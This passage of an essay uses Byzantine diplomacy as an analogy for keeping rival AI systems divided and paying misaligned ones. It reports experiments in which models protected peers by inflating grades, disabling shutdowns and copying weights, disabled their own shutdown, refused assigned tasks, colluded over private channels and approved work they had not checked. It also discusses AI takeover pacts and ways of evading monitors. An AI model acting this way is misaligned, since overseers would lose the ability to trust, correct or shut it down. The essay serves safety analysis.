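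Both papers assume that users know how each model behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. That assumption is demanding when the model is much more capable than the user. The theorem also concerns models that stay fixed after release, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit less well as AI agents begin to remember and adapt.

### The treasure chest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the book's website, describes an imaginary city of sociopaths with a few children nominally in charge. The sociopaths start out in factions that fight each other, which benefits the children. The children also use a great chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and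 Soares expect the children to stay in power only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

The emperors were in much the same position, but their walls and fleet protected the treasury for centuries. The comparison suggests that dividing rivals can still be useful, but only while the treasury is safe. The two sides disagree mainly about how long that would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares are especially worried about using rival AI systems to work out how to align a more powerful one. They liken this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers for ever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The sociopaths would have most reason to join forces when the ritual was nearly finished. The earlier illustration of payment or attack supports this argument. The ruler would normally attack only if his chance of success was above 20 per cent, but if he thought this year's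 payment was the last, any chance above 2 per cent would be enough.

Humans could respond by promising the AI systems more than a pittance, if the systems had reason to believe them. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering the other.

Monitoring is another difficulty. If Anyone Builds It points out that a monitor must be clever enough to see through the other systems' tricks, but not so clever that it might betray humans itself. In Drexler's design no single monitor has to meet this standard, because a deception has to get past all of them, but this helps only if the monitors fail in different ways.

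### Twenty systems smarter than their makers

Yudkowsky put a more general objection to Drexler. Suppose 20 entities are much smarter than you, and all of them would do better by cooperating with each other than by betraying each other. He thinks it is arrogant to expect to manoeuvre them into betrayal, because they may find a way out that you missed. Each could work out how the others reason, then cooperate if the others seemed likely enough to do the same. Humans couldn't join them because they couldn't predict the systems well enough. He added that anyone who could predict them that well might as well negotiate with a single system.

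Different goals wouldn't prevent such a pact. Suppose control of the future is worth 1 to each of two systems, and shutdown or defeat is worth 0. If they get rid of the humans and toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 1/2, compared with 0 if humans shut them both down. They would refuse only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could deliberately build two systems so exactly opposed.

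The argument is persuasive about systems that can predict each other well, but it doesn't establish that all capable systems can do so. Drexler's measures are meant to make such predictions harder, so that each system, like a hunter in the Stag Hunt, doubts that the others will cooperate. Another participant in the debate noted that a pact between AI systems would last only until one could overpower the other, and that either might prefer humans as an ally. In 1091 the Cumans had offers from both the Pechenegs and Alexios, and they chose Alexios.

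Yudkowsky also objects that a monitor looking for deception in other systems must think constantly about minds and how to fool them. He would rather build one system that works on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds, though he thinks that is unlikely to work too.

### Who gets to the negotiating table

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that powerful parties can combine against a weak one without unusual skill at prediction. They only need to communicate better with each other than the weak party can with them. He imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations both want. The nations hate each other, so the tribe offers to help one against the other. But the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. They understand each other's hints and have other business to settle, such as trade.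 One nation uses the tribe's offer to bargain with the other, which makes a better offer, and they agree on a division that leaves the tribe with nothing.

AI systems could bargain faster than any envoy, and perhaps more precisely. Ruthenis suggests that they might write down their goals exactly and build a joint successor to pursue a weighted mix of them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises the same possibility. The Avar khagan and the Persian king had no such way to guarantee a deal in 626, so each had to trust the other to share whatever they took. AI systems that could bind themselves in this way would avoid one of the main problems that kept the empire's enemies from combining.

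Better communication alone wouldn't be enough to stop AI systems from being set against each other, though. The Utigurs and Kutrigurs spoke the same language and still fought each other for Justinian's money. Humans could also limit communication between AI systems, as Drexler proposes, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that current models can already exchange hidden messages.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the course of AI, draws his comparison from colonial history. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided Africa and much of the rest of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He says that advising a Native American people to rely on the European balance of power for protection would have been disastrously wrong. AI systems might likewise compete fiercely and still exclude humans from any deal they reached.

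Weaker peoples did sometimes gain from rivalry between colonial powers. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, balanced Britain against France for decades, and Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, although it lost a good deal of territory. But the Haudenosaunee lost most of their leverage when Britain took Canada from France in 1763, much as Justinian's successors lost theirs when Bayan eliminated his rivals. Kokotajlo's comparison is strongest for peoples whose colonisers could simply take what they wanted, and humans would be in those peoples' position only once AI systems no longer needed anything humans controlled.

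### What weaker systems could do first

Early AI systems may be less capable and less coordinated than these arguments assume. They might be unable to predict each other reliably, keep a conspiracy going or seize the resources humans would use to pay them. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems, trained by current methods, would fail to cooperate with each other. But he asks what anyone would do with them that could stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later.

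Drexler would give AI systems limited tasks, such as engineering design, strategic planning, and exercises in which some systems attack a plan and others defend it. He wants to use their work to build physical defences while humans still have far more resources than any hostile system. Whatever stronger systems then planned would have little effect. This is like an emperor hiring his neighbours to build the walls of Constantinople. Another critic doubted that careful developers could do this before less careful ones built a single, more general system.

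## Which of the conditions hold between humans and AI systems

Much of the argument over rival AI systems is about how long humans could keep the upper hand. The eight conditions drawn from the Byzantine cases divide that question into smaller ones, and recent experiments bear on several of them. The researchers were not writing about Byzantium, so applying the conditions to AI is an inference. The judgements in the table, which describe the situation in late 2026, are also inferences.

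| Condition | Judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Several rivals, none able to absorb the others | Holds for a time, though the rivalry is doubtful | One system pulling far ahead, or developers deliberately giving systems different goals |
| Wealth that the rivals want but cannot seize | Holds for a time | Handing AI systems control of money, companies and infrastructure |
| The payer can go on paying | Holds now for the money, but not for trust | A long record of promises kept |
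| The payer knows the rivals better than they know each other | Holds for a time | Systems that recognise tests or reason in ways nobody can read |
| The payer can punish a broken promise and repair a mistake | Holds now | Copies running where developers cannot reach them |
| Distance or a choke point | Distance does not hold; control of the hardware holds for a time | AI systems running their own data centres |
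| The paying side is united | Does not hold | A binding agreement among companies and states |
| The balance of power changes slowly | Does not hold | A deliberate slowdown |

### Several rivals, none able to absorb the others

Companies in the United States and China make leading models, and no model can yet absorb the others as Bayan absorbed his neighbours. Whether the models are rivals is less clear. Humans who want AI systems to inform on each other need systems that are willing to get each other into trouble, and the best-known experiment on this suggests that by default they often aren't.

 

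Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes the scenarios, which were set at a fictional company called OpenBrain. One model had to grade another's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the first model did the job properly, the company would shut the other one down. The instructions never mentioned protecting the other model. The first model learned only how well the two had worked together.

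Every model protected its peer in some trials, by inflating the peer's marks, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about a peer, compared with 1 per cent when it did not.

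In 1091 an old quarrel over loot helped Alexios turn the Cumans against the Pechenegs. In these experiments, a hostile history with a peer made the models protect it less often but didn't stop them from doing so.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity". In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), one researcher objects that the models are just doing weird things, and another points out that the models learned from human writing, and humans tend to protect each other. Some critics suspected that the models had recognised a simulation. Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive.

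*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication study, replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI peer, so loyalty to other AI systems is unlikely to explain the behavior. The replication confirmed the direction of the original results in five models but not their size, and its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. In one model family, larger models tended to protect peers less, though not consistently.

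A reluctance to harm anyone is less alarming than an alliance among models, but it would still make models poor informers. However, these experiments tested what models do by default. Justinian had to pay Sandilch to attack his kinsmen, and the experiments didn't test whether a reward would change what a model reports.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more selfish kind of cooperation. Teams of AI agents shared a job, such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software work or transferring hospital patients, and two of the agents also had a private channel. The researchers measured each agent's "regret", or how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the rest of the team's.

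When models were not instructed to collude, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude, but 11 out of 19 is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce an increase in about half the models if the channel made no difference. The pair could also talk more than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation. An AI judge that read the messages found a clear increase in collusion in only two models.

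When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint score, the advantage grew in 15 models. Even then, agents often planned to collude but chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". This is mildly reassuring, but if the agents failed because they coordinated badly, more capable ones may succeed.

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated anyway, as Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE*.

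Developers have one advantage that emperors lacked, because they can influence what the other party wants. Some researchers suggest varying the training data and methods from one system to the next, so that a misaligned system has less reason to expect its successors to share its goals. Nobody knows how much variation this would take, and unfamiliar methods could introduce new faults.

### Wealth that the rivals want but cannot seize

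People who propose making deals with AI systems usually have in mind a misaligned system that isn't capable enough to have much chance of seizing power. Its developers will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may have entirely different goals. The weaker system therefore has poor prospects on its own and shares an interest with humans in stopping a later system from taking over.

Humans could offer an AI system money or computing time in exchange for evidence of its own misalignment, reports of what other copies of it have done, or honest work on making later systems safe. An AI can't own property or sue, so one version of the proposal puts the money in a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.

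Emperors generally knew that steppe rulers wanted gold, silk and sometimes land. It is much less clear what an AI system wants, if it wants anything. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

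Transformer also warns that rewarding evidence of past scheming could encourage a system to scheme, keep the evidence and exchange it for the reward. Procopius similarly complained that Justinian's payments encouraged one chief after another to raid the empire and then charge it for peace. The law professor Peter Salib points to the risk for the AI, which may lose more than the payment is worth if revealing its misalignment leads its developers to modify it or withhold it from use.

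*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, recommends paying AI systems in money or computing time, because both are useful for almost any goal. People would check how the system planned to spend them. Constantine VII set a similar limit when he advised his son to give the Pechenegs silk but never Greek fire.

For now, humans control most of what an AI system could want. But AI systems become more useful as people give them more control, and Forethought expects that, on the present course, they will run companies and advise world leaders. It compares paying them to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine, which adds little to their ability to stage a coup and may reduce their desire for one. This is a fair defence of small payments, but it likens AI systems to generals who already command the army.

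### Paying every year, and being believed

A steppe ruler weighed the emperor's payments against his chance of a successful attack. A misaligned AI could make the same comparison, and paying it enough to prevent an attack could be ruinous. It might hope to take everything humans own, and it might lose little by failing, because without a deal it couldn't pursue its goals anyway. If it values every extra dollar equally and has a 50 per cent chance of success, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything. They could hardly afford this, and the AI would have little reason to believe the offer.

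Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over a half-chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. In Forethought's main example, the value that the system places on having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

By this formula, $40 is worth 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.32. No amount can be worth more than 1, and $1,000 is already worth 0.99995, so owning the universe is hardly better than having $1,000.

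Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and q the chance that humans pay as promised. If failure and a broken promise both leave the AI with nothing, it prefers an offer of x dollars when

q × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p

The table applies this to an AI that thinks humans are 90 per cent likely to pay. The dollar figures are the present value of all future payments, rounded up.

| Chance of seizing everything | Offer needed if every dollar counts equally | Offer needed if the AI is risk-averse |
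|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11% of everything | $12 |
| 50% | More than 56% of everything | $82 |
| 80% | More than 89% of everything | $220 |
| 89% | Almost 99% of everything | $450 |
| 90% or more | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The price for the risk-averse AI stays low until its chance of seizing power almost equals the chance that humans will pay, and then no sum is enough. Humans' credibility would therefore limit a deal with such a system long before their money did. In Forethought's example, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of success and only 51 per cent confidence in being paid would accept about $394. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day, so developers could pay hundreds of times more to allow for mistakes.

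The training wouldn't have to be exact. With an aversion to risk 10,000 times weaker, the offer rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which may still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system. With too much aversion, the AI might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain wage. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that developers could train this trait, since the target is broad and they can reward it accurately, but warns that the training might also bring out less welcome traits. Emperors couldn't change their neighbours' appetite for risk, which was often large when a new khagan needed a victory to impress his followers.

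Persuading an AI that it will be paid is harder than finding the money. A promise is a credible commitment only if the other side has good reason to expect it to be kept. A Pecheneg prince could at least hold the emperor's silk before he went to war. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains why an AI would have reason to doubt a promise from humans. Developers constantly test models in invented situations, and they choose most of the information that models see. A model may be unable to tell its developer from a customer pretending to be one, and no law protects it from fraud.

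The draft policy has three main parts. The company would reserve special tags for statements it promises are true, and would try to stop anyone else from using them. It would make sure its models knew about the policy, and would not make false offers of cooperation to models that didn't. It would say that it intends to compensate AI systems harmed by helping it, and would keep the weights of models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later.

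The policy allows exceptions, including false statements between the tags in some safety tests, if the company has trained the model to expect them. However, the more kinds of deception a company gives up, the less it can learn from experiments. The simplest way to build trust may be to make small deals now and pay promptly, as Greenblatt and Fish did. Promises about the distant future are harder to believe, partly because the people who make them may no longer be in charge, as the Avars learned when Justin II succeeded Justinian.

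### Knowing the rivals better than they know each other

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI. The principal has trouble knowing what the agent is like (hidden information) and what it does after it starts work (hidden action). Justinian faced hidden information with the Avars, because he didn't know why they had come west, and Nikephoros faced hidden action with Sviatoslav.

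Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why AI agents have information that their supervisors lack. Each agent receives information that it doesn't automatically share. Its behaviour depends on weights that people can read as numbers but struggle to interpret. And its explanation of a decision may leave out some of the reasoning or be composed afterwards.

Paying by results can help with hidden action. In an example by Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard, but hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. This works because anyone can recognise gold. People can't yet recognise good research on AI alignment as easily, so Forethought suggests delaying some payments until they can. A five-year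 wait raises the $394 in its example to about $633.

Humans nevertheless have far better means of investigation than any emperor did. They can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results, whereas Justinian could not repeat his dealings with Bayan. The replication of the peer-preservation study made such a comparison by replacing an AI with a human employee.

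People can also examine what AI systems do in ordinary use. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied 180,000 transcripts and found 698 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. That is about 0.4 per cent, though this includes only behaviour visible in the transcripts.

This advantage could shrink. According to Axios, Anthropic has found that its models can detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Rauba and colleagues add that the reasoning of future models will be harder to follow if it is no longer in words. Copies of one model may also understand each other better than any human understands them.

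### An army to punish and repair

If an AI system breaks a promise, its developer can switch it off, restrict what it does or retrain it. The Byzantines had no equivalent of retraining. John I had to drive Sviatoslav out of Bulgaria by force, and couldn't make him prefer to live in Kiev.

Luo and colleagues found that retraining can lead AI agents to break a rule. In their experiment, two agents did separate tasks and then checked each other's work, ten times in a row. An agent could approve its partner's work only after receiving a complete record of it, but the messages were too short to carry the record, so the agents were supposed to reject everything. Because the work was usually correct, the feedback repeatedly marked these rejections as mistakes, and the agents gradually began to approve work they hadn't checked.

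Luo and colleagues retrained a mid-sized model with rewards that depended on whether the agent had the evidence, not on whether its guess was right. After fewer than 200 practice runs, the share of rounds in which both agents approved unchecked work fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, with no detectable loss in how well they did their own tasks. But the training targeted one kind of misbehaviour that a simple program could detect, and a developer can't so easily train away a fault that it hasn't found.

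Punishing a broken promise also requires knowing who made it. Transformer points out that an agreement with one running copy of a model may not bind the others. The emperor's envoys had the same problem with the Pechenegs, whose princes could each swear an oath but couldn't commit the rest. Forethought proposes paying every copy separately, which is affordable if each needs only a few cents a day.

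Some terms of a deal are easier to enforce than others. Humans can check immediately whether an AI has produced convincing evidence of its misalignment, but they can't check a promise never to seize power until much later. Some supporters of deals reject threats because they think it is wrong to threaten minds that humans have created and dangerous to begin relations with powerful systems that way. Withholding a future payment is milder, and it was enough for Heraclius after 626, though Constantinople's walls also protected him.

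Developers hold this advantage as long as they control every copy. In the peer-preservation experiments, several models interfered with shutdowns or copied weights, which suggests that developers could lose that control, although the models did this only in tests.

### Distance and choke points

No distance like the steppe separates humans from AI systems, which work inside companies' networks, write the companies' software and read their email. In this they are more like the Pechenegs around Sofia than the Utigurs beyond the Don. When the peer-preservation study repeated one scenario with software that companies use to run agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights to another server, as Kahn reports. A model is also easier to move than a steppe people, who needed a frozen river or a fleet to cross the Danube, because it needs only a file transfer and a computer large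 enough to run it.

Data centres are the best choke point humans have, because the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, along with electricity and people to maintain them. As at the Dnieper rapids, a small force there can stop a much larger one. But the Pechenegs, who held the rapids, had their own reasons for letting traders through, and the owners of data centres likewise earn money by keeping them running.

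Some positions inside an organisation are choke points too, and people may give these to AI systems without noticing. This would be a mistake similar to an emperor letting a foreign ally hold the only bridge. In the hospital version of the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, one agent controlled supplies that the other departments needed. When the researchers instructed groups of agents to pursue a hidden aim, those that included this agent succeeded more reliably than those made up only of departments.

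### A united paying side

The companies that would have to make offers to AI systems compete with one another, and so do the states they work in. Botaneiates paid his Turkish allies in gold, but Melissenos, who had less to offer, let Turks into towns. A company that fears falling behind is similarly tempted to give its systems more access than it would otherwise consider safe, because it gets the benefit of faster work and shares the risk with everyone else.

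Rival payers could also bid for the same system. Forethought accepts that if a developer can buy an AI's cooperation cheaply, an outsider might too. But it expects a risk-averse AI to trust its developer more, because an outsider's offer could be a test and the outsider might never pay. This is plausible, but it depends on the developer having a better reputation than its competitors, and false offers give an AI reason to distrust developers as well as outsiders.

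One company's dishonesty can also damage another's credibility, since models learn from text about the whole industry. A company also cannot make promises for a government, let alone for humanity. A Byzantine plan failed for a similar reason in 917. John Bogas had hired the Pechenegs and Romanos Lekapenos had the ships to carry them, but neither man could make commitments for the other.

Some people at competing AI companies want more unity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. It is encouraging that employees of competitors agreed on a text, but they were asking for ways to set a common pace, and their employers have not committed to one.

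### Slow change

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks these systems can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Constantinople could not adapt quickly enough when Bayan went from asking for presents to ruling the Carpathian Basin in ten years.

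Nobody has a reliable way to convert the length of a software task into a chance of seizing power, but an offer based on last year's systems could be badly wrong for this year's. If an AI's chance of success rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the offer needed in the table would rise from $12 to $82 for a risk-averse system, an increase that a generous initial offer would already cover. For a system that valued every dollar equally, the offer needed would rise from a ninth of everything to more than half. Risk aversion would therefore lower the price and also give humans some protection against rapid change.

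Offering to pay an AI wouldn't help once it thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. If progress is fast enough, there may be only a short period when AI systems are strong enough to be worth paying but not too strong to accept. Deals would have to be ready before that period began, and the trust they require takes years to build.

Developers can at least keep their old partners. A Byzantine envoy might spend ten years winning over a Pecheneg prince and then have to start again with the prince's cousin. A company that has saved a model's weights can run the same model again years later, pay it what it is owed and ask it to help judge a successor. But at the present rate of change, the older model might not understand the newer one well enough to be useful.
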